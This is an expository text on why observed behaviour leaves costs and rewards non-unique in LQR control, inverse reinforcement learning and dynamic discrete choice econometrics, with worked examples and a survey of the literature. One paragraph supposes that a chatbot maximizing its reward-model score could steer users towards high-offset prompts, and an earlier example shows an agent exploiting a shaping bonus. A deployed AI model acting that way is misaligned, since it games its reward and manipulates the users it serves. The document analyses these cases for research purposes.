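Every equivalent Q with the same R arises in this way. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ both lead to the gain K, and let P₁ and P₂ solve their Riccati equations. The gain formula requires BᵀP₁ = BᵀP₂ = RK, so Y = P₁ − P₂ satisfies BᵀY = 0. Subtracting one Riccati equation from the other gives Q₂ = Q₁ + AᵀY + YA. This Y is the free matrix in Jameson and Kreindler's construction, where BᵀP = RK determines P only up to a symmetric matrix Y with BᵀY = 0.

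With n state variables and m independent controls, Y has (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 free entries. With one state variable and one control it has none, so a gain of 2 and an effort weight of 1 were enough to give q = 4 on the plant x' = u. With ten state variables and one control, Q has 55 distinct entries and the gain has only 10 numbers, so 45 entries remain free. Requiring Q to be positive semidefinite limits the values of these entries but usually doesn't fix them.

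### The mass on a track

The smallest plant with this freedom is the mass on a frictionless track, which control theorists call the double integrator. Let x₁ be its distance from the target, x₂ its velocity and u the force on it, so that x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = u. Suppose R = 1 and an observer sees the law u = −x₁ − 2x₂, so that K = (1, 2). This law brings the mass from rest to the target without overshooting.

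The condition BᵀP = K gives P₁₂ = 1 and P₂₂ = 2 but leaves P₁₁ open. Putting P into Q = KᵀK − AᵀP − PA gives

Q₁₁ = 1, Q₂₂ = 2, Q₁₂ = 2 − P₁₁.

The weights on position and velocity are therefore fixed, but the weight on their product is not. A positive semidefinite Q requires Q₁₂² ≤ Q₁₁Q₂₂ = 2, so Q₁₂ can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41. All of the costs

x₁² + 2Q₁₂x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + u²

in this range lead to the same law.

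The product x₁x₂ does not affect the motion because velocity, x₂, is the rate of change of position, x₁, so x₁x₂ is half the rate of change of x₁². Over any path to the target, 2Q₁₂x₁x₂ therefore adds up to −Q₁₂ times the square of the starting distance. If the mass starts at rest at a distance of 1, the total cost is 2 for Q₁₂ = 0, 1 for Q₁₂ = 1 and 3 for Q₁₂ = −1. The motion is the same in all three cases, although an observer who could see the agent's running total would know which cost applied.

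The three costs nevertheless describe different preferences. Suppose the mass is at x₁ = 1 and no force acts on it. With Q₁₂ = 0, the cost at that moment is lowest when the mass is at rest. With Q₁₂ = 1, it is lowest when the mass moves towards the target at a speed of 0.5, and with Q₁₂ = −1, when the mass moves away at that speed. An agent with the last of these costs still goes to the target exactly as the others do, because returning adds as much cost as moving away removed.

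Kalman's test for optimality has the same blind spot. When the force oscillates at frequency ω, the position and velocity of the mass oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, so their product averages zero over each cycle. The formula for the return difference therefore becomes

|F(ω)|² = 1 + Q₁₁/ω⁴ + Q₂₂/ω².

Measurements at all frequencies would determine Q₁₁ and Q₂₂ exactly, but they contain no information about Q₁₂.

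### Several controls with an unknown R

If the observer doesn't know R either, a second kind of freedom appears. When two costs (Q₁, R₁) and (Q₂, R₂) lead to the same gain, the Riccati equations imply that the second cost minus the first equals

(u + Kx)ᵀ(R₂ − R₁)(u + Kx) − d(xᵀ(P₂ − P₁)x)/dt.

The last part is again a boundary term. The first part is zero whenever the controller follows the observed law, so it cannot be inferred from the observed behaviour.

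With one control, a change in R amounts to a change of scale, perhaps together with a change like the one in Q₁₂. With several controls it can do more. Suppose a pilot corrects an error h in height with one control and an error b in bearing with another, where h' = u₁ and b' = u₂, and the observed law is u₁ = −2h and u₂ = −b. Then the cost

4h² + u₁² + c(b² + u₂²)

explains the law for every positive c. The two tasks don't interact, so the pilot never has to trade one against the other, and the behaviour doesn't reveal which matters more. An analyst who sets R to the identity matrix gets c = 1, but this value comes from the convention and not from the pilot.

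Real aircraft come close to this case. Linearized models of aerospace vehicles separate into longitudinal motion (such as pitching) and lateral motion (such as rolling), as Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022) note in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Several earlier methods for estimating a cost in real time assumed that only one cost fits, which rules out such systems. Town and colleagues dropped this assumption. They measure how far the estimate is from satisfying the conditions for optimality along the recorded data, rather than the usual distance from the expert's cost. Under their conditions on the data, the estimate converges to an equivalent cost, or to the expert's own cost up to scale if no other cost fits.

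### Recent theorems for plants with noise

*Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation for the stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control* (Sun and Jia, 2024) proves similar results for a plant on which the noise grows with the state and the control. This noise contributes to the expected rate of change of xᵀYx, so the conditions for equivalence contain extra terms. Otherwise the theorem on non-uniqueness has the same form as the older result. The difference between two equivalent costs must satisfy two linear conditions, one from the gain and one from the Riccati equation.

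Their numerical example shows how far apart equivalent costs can be. The expert's cost is 5x₁² + 5x₂² + u². The algorithm knows neither this cost nor the dynamics. It sets the effort weight to 1, starts from a small Q and increases it until the resulting gain matches the expert's. It stops at

1.20x₁² + 4.62x₁x₂ + 5.16x₂² + u²,

with a gain within 0.3% of the expert's. The recovered weight on x₁² is about a quarter of the true one, and the recovered cost has a large product term that the expert's lacks.

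The boundary term explains almost all of this difference. Apart from the noise, the plant in the example is

x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 2u, x₂' = 2.2x₁ + 1.7x₂ + 1.6u.

The control u can't immediately affect the quantity 1.6x₁ − 2x₂, because its two contributions cancel. Adding 0.2 times the rate of change of this quantity's square to the expert's cost gives 1.16x₁² + 4.67x₁x₂ + 5.16x₂² + u², which is very close to the algorithm's answer. The algorithm found the expert's behaviour and one of the many costs that produce it. If it had started at the expert's own Q, it would have stayed there.

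Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*, add sudden shocks at random times, such as a cyberattack or a credit default. Their theorem on the "equivalence of cost functionals" concerns a second cost that the expert's law also minimizes. If subtracting it from the expert's cost leaves positive definite weights, the law minimizes the remainder too. The expert's cost is then the sum of two costs equivalent to it. For the mass on the track, x₁² + 2x₂² + u² is half the cost with Q₁₂ = 1 plus half the cost with Q₁₂ = −1.

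This theorem's condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. It requires the subtracted cost to put a positive definite weight on effort, so it doesn't directly cover a change in Q alone, such as moving Q₁₂ from 0 to 1. The calculation with P₁ and P₂ covers that change, and on a plant without noise it also shows that no other equivalent Q exists for the same R.

### Potential shaping

In machine learning, the corresponding result came from an attempt to help agents learn. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives an agent little guidance, so designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 5 for entering the kitchen in the house where each step in the kitchen gives a reward of 1. For an agent in the kitchen, staying there is still worth 10, but walking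 out and back in repeatedly to collect the bonus is worth about 29.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to extra rewards that are not differences in a potential. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and potential shaping adds

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s'. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so the value of every policy from a given starting state changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

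With a potential of 5 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, the agent gains 4.5 for entering the kitchen, loses 0.5 for each step it stays there and loses 5 for leaving. Staying in the kitchen is now worth 10 − 5 = 5, and pacing from the kitchen is worth about 0.3. Both values are 5 lower than under the original reward, so pacing is no longer better than staying.

This is the discrete, discounted counterpart of adding d(xᵀYx)/dt to the regulator's cost, with xᵀYx as the potential. If a controller discounts future costs at a rate ρ, adding the rate of change of the potential minus ρ times the potential leaves its behaviour unchanged. For the mass on the track, with x₁² as the potential, this term is 2x₁x₂ − ρx₁². Behaviour then no longer determines even the weight on position, because an increase in Q₁₂ can offset a decrease in Q₁₁.

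Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the MDP, the only safe changes to the reward are potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. Any other extra reward could, under some transition probabilities, make the agent choose a policy that is suboptimal for the original reward. A designer can use this result to identify extra rewards that do no harm, but an observer of behaviour is usually studying a particular MDP and needs to know every reward that fits the behaviour there.

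### What soft-optimal behaviour leaves open

For soft-optimal behaviour, the two questions have nearly the same answer. The softmax formula amounts to σ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s, a)V(s').

Suppose the observer knows the choice probabilities π, the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the noise scale σ. The only unknown is then the value function V, and the behaviour gives no information about it. For any function v of the state, the reward r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a] has v as its value function and the observed π as its soft-optimal policy. This is because Q(s, a) becomes σ log π(a|s) + v(s), and since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the smooth maximum of Q is v(s). Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state.

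Econometricians had this theorem first. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) analysed what can be learned about rewards from recorded choices in models like Rust's. They built on Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller's 1993 idea for working back from observed choice probabilities to values. In the soft-optimal model, the difference between the log-probabilities of two actions in the same state equals the difference in their values Q, divided by σ. Choices therefore show how actions compare within a state, but not how good the state itself is. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) restates the result that two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

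In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved the theorem for agents with an entropy bonus. They acknowledge a similar result by Magnac and Thesmar, which rests on a different source of randomness. They explain that the difficulty arises because Q mixes the immediate reward with preferences about future states, and observed choices reflect only the mixture.

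The house shows how misleading the mixture can be. Take again the agent that moves on 70% of steps and stays on 30%, with σ = 1 and γ = 0.9. With v = 0 everywhere, the formula gives the log-policy reward, which describes an agent that prefers moving in either room. With v = 2 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, it gives:

| Room | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | −1.20 | −2.16 |
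| Kitchen | −1.00 | 1.64 |

Leaving the hall penalises this agent even more than staying there. It mostly leaves anyway, because from the kitchen it can earn the reward of 1.64 for coming back. Both agents move and stay with exactly the same probabilities.

The true reward differs from the log-policy reward only by shaping, with the true value function as the potential. The regulator's costs have the same structure. If cross terms are allowed and R is fixed, every quadratic cost that explains the gain K has the form

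(u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) − d(xᵀPx)/dt

for some symmetric matrix P. The first part restates the observed law, just as σ log π(a|s) restates the observed policy. The second part is a boundary term, and P is as free here as v is in the MDP.

The size of the set follows from counting the unknowns. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 values. The observer sees 4 choice probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so only 3 are independent, or 30 in all. The other 10 unknowns are the values v(s), one for each state. More data from the same agent in the same environment would make the estimates of these 30 probabilities more precise but wouldn't add any new independent ones. Researchers can pick one member of the set by convention, or shrink the set with data from other environments.

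Restricting the class of rewards can also remove some of the freedom, as forbidding cross terms does in the LQR problem. If the reward may depend only on the state, shaping stays within the class only when the expected next value of the potential is the same for every action. This corresponds to BᵀY = 0, meaning that the control has no immediate effect on the potential. In the house, the two actions lead to different rooms, so the potential must be the same in both, and soft-optimal behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant. For an agent on a track, the action may change its speed while its next position depends only on its present position and speed. Any function of position can then serve as the potential, so the state-only reward remains ambiguous, as Q₁₂ did for the mass.

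These theorems assumed a finite set of actions, and Cao and colleagues also assumed finitely many states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to very general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In these tasks, the potential may change from step to step but must be zero after the last one. They also find a second kind of freedom, which is that the reward can be anything in situations the agent has no chance of reaching, such as being in a sealed cellar in the house. A soft-optimal agent gives every available action some chance, so the unreachable situations are the same whatever its reward is.

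The extension assumes bounded rewards, so it doesn't strictly include a quadratic cost on an unlimited range of states, although the algebra is the same. It also covers the common case of a reward written as a weighted sum of chosen features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a change in the weights can't be detected from behaviour exactly when the corresponding combination of features amounts to shaping, apart from its values in situations the agent never meets. A short list of features can therefore remove the ambiguity, but not if any combination of them meets this condition.

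### Why strict optimality leaves a cone

An agent that always takes its best action reveals less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterizing, for each particular task, all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies. For an observer who has seen a single deterministic policy, a short calculation gives all the rewards that explain it. They are the rewards of the form

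r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s, a)v(s') − g(s, a),

where v is any function of the state, and g is zero for the observed action and zero or more for every other action. Here v(s) is the value of following the policy from state s, and g(s, a) is the loss from departing from it once by taking action a.

The soft-optimal formula has the same form, with −σ log π(a|s) in place of g(s, a). Choice frequencies therefore measure the losses of a soft-optimal agent, whereas strictly optimal behaviour shows only that the losses aren't negative. In the house with rewards of 0 and 1, the loss is 0.9 both for staying in the hall and for leaving the kitchen, but losses of 0.001 and 500 would produce the same optimal policy.

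With 10 states and 4 actions, v again gives 10 free numbers, and g gives another 30 that only have to be non-negative. The 30 equations for a soft-optimal agent become 30 inequalities, so the set of rewards that fit extends in all 40 dimensions. The set is a cone with the zero reward at its tip, because adding two rewards that fit, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another that fits.

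The LQR controller is also strictly optimal, and its equivalent costs also form a cone, but a much thinner one. For the mass on the track, a cost has four weights, Q₁₁, Q₁₂, Q₂₂ and R, and the observed law leaves only two of them free: R and, within limits, Q₁₂. The law is more informative than a commuter's choice between two roads because the force can take any value. No slight change to the best force can lower the total cost, so the derivative of that cost with respect to the force must be zero. This gives an equation, which restricts the weights more than the inequality given by the commuter's choice.

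This advantage also depends on assuming that the cost is quadratic. Without that assumption, an analyst could replace (u + Kx)² with any function that is zero when u = −Kx and positive otherwise. That function would play the same role as g, and the analyst could learn as little about it from the controller's behaviour as about the losses in the house from the agent's choice of rooms.

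## Fixing a scale and a reference point

Researchers who want a single cost from a set of equivalent ones usually choose it by convention. Some conventions fix the scale, and others fix a reference point, such as the reward for doing nothing. A convention is harmless if the analyst would reach the same answer with any cost in the set. This is usually true for questions about behaviour in the observed environment, but often not when the environment changes.

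### One known weight

For a regulator with one control, the usual convention is to set R = 1. This excludes the zero cost and fixes the scale. It assumes only that control effort has a positive weight, which the LQR problem requires anyway. Effort is then the unit of cost, so a weight of q = 4 means that an error of 1 adds as much to the cost as a control of 2.

With several controls, R is a matrix, and conventions differ in how much of it they fix. Kamalapurkar takes R to be diagonal and treats its first entry as known, "without loss of generality". *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar, 2018) does the same for nonlinear plants. A known, non-zero weight excludes the all-zero answer and fixes the scale. Since no diagonal entry of a positive definite R can be zero, the convention loses only information about the scale.

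Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, instead fix the sum of R's diagonal entries at the number of controls. This too removes only the common scale. Setting R to the identity matrix satisfies their condition but also fixes every entry of R. Suppose a pilot corrects height with one control and bearing with another. The sum convention allows effort weights of 1 and 1, or of 0.5 and 1.5, while the identity matrix allows only the first pair.

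To detect such cases, Yu and colleagues also compute how sensitive the optimality conditions are to changes in the weights that keep their sum fixed, and use the lowest sensitivity as an index. For the pilot this index is zero, because all the conditions still hold when one task is made more important and the other less so. When the index is zero, no convention about scale can supply the missing information.

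### Weights that sum to 1 or have unit length

In inverse optimization, analysts often require the weights to sum to 1. The costs with 0 ≤ d₁ ≤ d₂ explained the commuter's choice of the motorway, and they form a wedge with its tip at zero. Requiring d₁ + d₂ = 1 reduces the wedge to a line segment from (0, 1) to (½, ½). This excludes the zero cost, and the problem remains a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

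The convention assumes that the true weights have a positive sum. If a driver dislikes each minute on the road exactly as much as she likes each kilometre of coastline, her weights are 1 and −1, and no multiple of them sums to 1. The convention is therefore safe only when the analyst knows the sign of every weight. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) relies on it in one proof, which assumes that the true cost is a weighted average of known features. The convention also does not exclude every uninformative answer. For a commuter who must make exactly one trip, the costs (½, ½) make both roads equally good.

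Requiring the weights to have length 1, so that d₁² + d₂² = 1, allows any combination of signs and excludes only the zero vector. However, the set of permitted weights is then not convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points can leave the set. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but the point halfway between them has length 0.71. Efficient optimization methods depend on convexity, and without it a program may stop at an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Allowing any length up to 1 makes the set convex but also permits the zero vector, and with it the zero cost.

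One solution is to define the length of a vector as its largest entry, ignoring signs. Every permitted vector then has an entry equal to 1 or −1, and its other entries lie between these values. The analyst can solve one linear program for each choice of entry and sign, or 2n programs for n weights, and keep the best answer.

### When the fixed weight is really zero

Fixing a particular weight at 1 fails if its true value is zero. The plant x' = x + u shows this clearly. With R = 1, a gain of k implies q = k(k − 2), so a gain of 2 implies q = 0. This controller puts no price on error and merely uses the least effort that brings the state back to zero. An analyst who fixes the weight on error at q = 1 and solves for the effort weight gets r = 1/(k(k − 2)), which has no value at k = 2. The trouble also affects nearby gains:

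| Measured gain | q if r = 1 | r if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | −0.02 | −50 |
| 2.001 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 2.01 | 0.02 | 50 |

A measurement error of half a per cent hardly changes the estimate under one convention, but under the other it can turn a very large penalty on effort into a large reward for it.

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, analyses the same problem in models of choice between two options. Econometricians have often fixed one coefficient at 1 since the early 1990s. The commuter's cost, time plus w times distance, does this by fixing the weight on time. A driver who cares only about distance then has no finite w. Two drivers who both put a weight of 1 on distance, and weights of 0.01 and 0.005 on time, have almost the same preferences, but their values of w are 100 and 200. A driver who slightly enjoys time on the road, with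 a weight of −0.01, also has very similar preferences, but the convention puts this driver in a separate set of answers, where the weight on time is −1.

These distortions cause two problems for statistics. First, many proofs that an estimate converges to the truth require the possible parameters to lie in a bounded set, so researchers assume that w is at most some number M. Gao points out that this is a substantive assumption about drivers, because it excludes everyone whose weight on time is less than 1/M of their weight on distance. Second, confidence intervals for w are hard to interpret, because a difference of 100 can be trivial when w is large and enormous when w is small. Scaling the weights to unit length avoids both problems, because it allows every direction of preference and keeps similar preferences close together. But w is easier to compute with, so the analyst has to choose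 between easier computation and treating all preferences alike.

### Excluding constant costs in continuous problems

Problems with continuous states and actions have no finite list of weights, so Kamoutsi and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the loss g(s, a) from departing once from the expert's policy to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. A constant cost makes every loss zero, so it can't satisfy the constraint. The argument requires that the agent might start in any state, because the optimality conditions don't determine the losses in states that the agent never visits.

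The constraint also excludes every cost that consists only of potential shaping, because such a cost makes all behaviour equally good. The constraint is linear, so the set of permitted costs remains convex. However, it doesn't fix a reference point. In the house with a hall and a kitchen, the integral becomes a sum over four combinations of room and action. With rewards of 0 and 1, the two losses of 0.9 add up to 1.8, so the constraint requires dividing the rewards by 1.8, which gives 0 and 0.56. Rewards of −5 and 100 become −0.03 and 0.53. The kitchen is better by 0.56 in both cases, but the two pairs of rewards still differ by a constant.

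### Comparing people

Because the scale is chosen by convention, we can't use the inferred numbers to tell who cares more. The commuter who cares only about time and has a noise scale of σ = 5 takes the motorway on about 88% of mornings, and so does the one with w = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. Suppose a council must close the motorway to one of them and wants to know who would lose more. If it follows the common convention of setting σ = 1 for everybody, the motorway is better by 2 units for each commuter, so their losses look equal. If it instead sets each person's weight on time to 1, and has seen enough other choices to estimate w and σ, the first commuter loses the equivalent of 10 minutes and the second about 1 minute.

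Both answers come from the conventions, not from the commuters' choices. One convention assumes that the typical size of the hidden influences is the same for both people, and the other assumes that a minute is equally bad for both.

Money provides a common unit for measuring welfare. Gao shows that in the standard logit model of demand, the change in consumers' welfare measured in money is the same under every normalization, because the free scale cancels against the weight on price. Comparing these changes between people still requires treating a pound as equally important to everyone. Levels of welfare and percentage changes in welfare also depend on where the zero is set. As Gao notes, warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius and 3.6% in kelvin.

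### A reference point in every state

A single scale is not enough for a soft-optimal agent in a Markov decision process. As Magnac and Thesmar showed, rewards in such a model are determined only up to one free number per state. The classic convention in econometrics is to choose a reference action, such as doing nothing or leaving the market, and to set its reward to zero in every state. Kang proves that this determines all the other rewards. With σ = 1, the reward formula for the reference action b becomes

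0 = log π(b|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s') | s, b].

Each state has one such equation and one unknown value, V(s). Because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution, and the reward formula then gives the reward for every other action.

The agent in the house moves on 70% of steps and stays on 30%. If staying is the reference action, the equation is 0 = log 0.3 + V − 0.9V in either room, so V = 12.04 and the reward for moving is 0.85. If moving is the reference action, the reward for staying is −0.85. A third convention requires the rewards in each state to average zero, which gives 0.42 for moving and −0.42 for staying.

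*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* treats all of these as cases of one rule. The analyst chooses probabilities μ(a|s) over actions and a number g(s) for each state, and requires

Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s).

The rule is the reference-action convention if μ gives one action a probability of 1, and the zero-average convention if μ is uniform and g is zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same rule and adds that fixing the value of a known policy in every state is another case of it.

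If people rarely take the reference action, its estimated probability is imprecise, and the error affects every reward. Fixing the average reward over actions instead reduces this problem and also works when actions are continuous. The value of that average in each state, g(s), can come from data. For example, an analyst studying medical decisions might set g(s) to the average recorded outcome of patients in state s under standard care. Because the constraint is then a measurement, the resulting rewards have a meaning that doesn't depend only on convention.

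### Canonical forms and pairwise comparisons

Sometimes the rewards are already known and the question is whether two of them differ in substance. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a method that first converts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. For a reward R(s, a, s') that may depend on the next state, the canonical form is

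R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the analyst chooses, the same one for S and S'. If someone adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R, the first term in the expectation cancels γΦ(s') and the second cancels −Φ(s). The last one removes the averages of Φ that are left over. The method then measures how closely the two canonical forms correlate, which also removes differences in scale. It needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities, because it compares the rewards on all combinations of state, action and next state, including impossible ones.

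Reward models for chatbots have a simpler free offset. Developers train these models by showing people two answers to the same prompt, asking which is better, and fitting scores so that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every difference unchanged, so the comparisons determine the scores only up to a separate offset for each prompt. The offset doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt scores best. But an answer that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another, and a rule that blocks every answer with a score below zero depends on offsets that the comparisons don't determine.

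The offset can be ignored when choosing an answer only because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. In a longer conversation, the answer does affect the next prompt, and a chatbot that maximizes its total score could gain by steering users towards prompts with high offsets. For a sequence of choices, an offset in one state leaves behaviour unchanged only if the rewards for actions that lead to that state fall by the discounted value of the offset. These compensating changes make normalization risky when the dynamics change.

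### The closed road

Kang calls the reference-action convention "a normalization, not a restriction" because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. A small example shows how far this is true.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is in either state 0 or state 1. In state 0 it can stay, for a reward of 0, or move to state 1, for a reward of −1. In state 1 it stays forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step, so the value of being there is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From state 0, moving is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and staying forever is worth 0, so the agent moves.

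An analyst who doesn't know the rewards might set the reward for staying to zero in both states. This is correct in state 0, but in state 1 it replaces a reward of 1 with 0, so the value of being there falls from 10 to 0. For going to still be worth 8, its reward must rise from −1 to 8. This change is potential shaping with a potential of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The two rewards produce identical behaviour, even for a soft-optimal agent. With σ = 1, such an agent in state 0 chooses to go about 57% of the time under either reward.

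If the road then closes, an agent that tries to go ends up back in state 0. Under the true reward, each attempt gives a reward of −1 and achieves nothing, so staying is best. Under the normalized reward, each attempt still gives 8, so the best policy is to keep trying forever. The soft-optimal agent would try on 27% of steps under the true reward and on 99.97% under the normalized one.

This is consistent with the theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping is safe for any transition probabilities, because their shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Before the closure, going always led to state 1, so the term was 0.9 × 10 = 9. After the closure, going leads back to state 0, so the term is 0 and the shaped reward would be −1, as it should be. The analyst's reward, however, depends only on state and action, so it still includes the 9 for going.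 The analyst could not have corrected this from the data, which contain no case of going that ended in state 0. Gleave's canonical forms, which also cover that transition, would differ for these two rewards.

The normalized reward also misrepresents how well off the agent is. State 1 is actually worth 10 and state 0 is worth 8, but under the normalized reward state 1 is worth 0 and state 0 is still worth 8. Someone who relied on the normalized reward to help the agent would keep it away from the state it is trying to reach.

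Kang is therefore right about behaviour in the environment where the data come from. Each policy that gives every action a positive probability has exactly one normalized reward that explains it. But when that reward is used to predict behaviour in a new environment, the convention restricts what the true reward can be. Adding the same constant to all rewards in this example would be harmless, but setting the reward for staying to zero in every state means assuming that staying is equally good everywhere. If it is, the normalized reward equals the true one up to a constant and also gives the right prediction after the closure.

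### Which predictions survive

By Gao's general test, a prediction doesn't depend on the normalization if it has the same value for all parameters that are equivalent under the model. If its value differs among them, the data can't determine the prediction, even if a normalization makes it seem unique.

For the agent in state 0, the test is easy to carry out. Let r₀ and r₁ be the rewards for staying in states 0 and 1. By the formula for soft-optimal rewards, the observed behaviour requires

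reward for going = 8 + 10r₀ − 9r₁.

Once the road has closed, both actions lead back to state 0, so only the difference between their rewards matters. The reward for going minus the reward for staying is 8 − 9(r₁ − r₀), which is 8 if r₀ = r₁ = 0 but −1 under the true values, r₀ = 0 and r₁ = 1. The data do not determine r₁ − r₀. If the road instead stays open and a toll lowers the reward for going by 9, the normalized and true rewards give the same prediction. Going is worth −1 relative to staying under both the true reward (−10 + 9) and the normalized one (8 − 9), so the agent stays in both cases.

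Econometricians have worked out this distinction in general. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a 2014 result by Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki that normalization leads to serious errors in predictions for new transition probabilities or a new discount factor. The same happens in the example when the discount factor is 0.4. Going is truly worth −1 + 0.4/0.6 = −0.33, so the agent should stay, but the normalized reward still makes going worth 8.

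Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, extended the analysis to almost any change in a model of this kind. Their main results for behaviour are:

| Change | Do the data determine the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to rewards | Yes |
| Removing an action | Yes, if this leaves the set of states as it was |
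| Changing some rewards by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group the rewards of another | No, except in special cases |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Generally not |

The example also shows why applying a percentage change to a normalized reward can give the wrong prediction. If the cost of going rises tenfold, the true reward for going is −10 and the agent stays. Multiplying the normalized reward by ten gives 80, which makes going more attractive.

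For a change in transition probabilities, an analyst can check the condition before estimating any reward. Let P_a be the transition matrix if the agent always takes action a, and P_b the one for the reference action. The new behaviour is determined if the matrix

(I − γP_a)(I − γP_b)⁻¹

is the same before and after the change, for every action a. Its entries show how the inferred reward for a responds to the reward assumed for b. In the example, the entry that links going from state 0 to staying in state 1 is −9 before the closure, as in the formula above, and 0 afterwards.

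Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show how this affects applied models of firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers usually set one of three quantities to zero: the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entry, or the scrap value that a firm recovers when it leaves. If they set the fixed cost to zero, operating looks too profitable, and the model can match the observed entry and exit only with entry costs and scrap values that are too high. The model then greatly overstates how much firms would receive from a subsidy that pays a percentage of the entry cost, and it predicts that they will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. If researchers instead set the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost is too low or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

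The same issue arises in Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at any mileage, then varied this cost to obtain a demand curve for engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost may depend on mileage, the data don't determine how replacements respond to a percentage increase in the cost.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied real choices about the use of American farmland. An earlier model by Paul Scott described whether owners plant crops on a field, and set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. The researchers added land resale prices to measure how much a field is worth in each state, which let them estimate those costs. Their estimates led them to reject Scott's assumption that the costs were zero. Both models still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop prices, as the theory requires.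 But they predicted responses in different directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertilizer. The comparison relies on further assumptions about land markets, but the models disagree regardless of which one is right.

The convention remains common because data on the missing rewards are rare. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) adopts it for that reason but warns that it is "not innocuous". Analysts can also assume a specific formula for the rewards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that this assumption is enough to determine most of the published predictions about more volatile markets, provided the formula is correct. Predicting welfare takes more than predicting behaviour, so analysts can predict how some policies change what people do but not how well off they are. When agents respond to each other, even the effect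 of adding a known amount to one agent's rewards can be undetermined, because the addition changes how the others behave.

The data determine only a narrow set of predictions exactly, so a more cautious approach is to report the range of predictions that fit the data. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for this in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Weak assumptions are sometimes enough to reach a conclusion. In the closed-road example, an analyst who assumes only that travelling is no more pleasant than staying put can conclude that the agent should stop trying.

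### Rewards that transfer

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem when they wanted to train a robot in one environment and use the inferred reward in another. They don't need the true reward to compare policies in the original environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that any reward that explains the behaviour, even log π(a|s), gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. In the example, going is better than staying by 8 under both rewards.

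To find a reward that also works elsewhere, Justin Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial IRL in 2017. The method trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of a learner, while the learner tries to become indistinguishable from the expert. The classifier's score for a step from s to s' has the form

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

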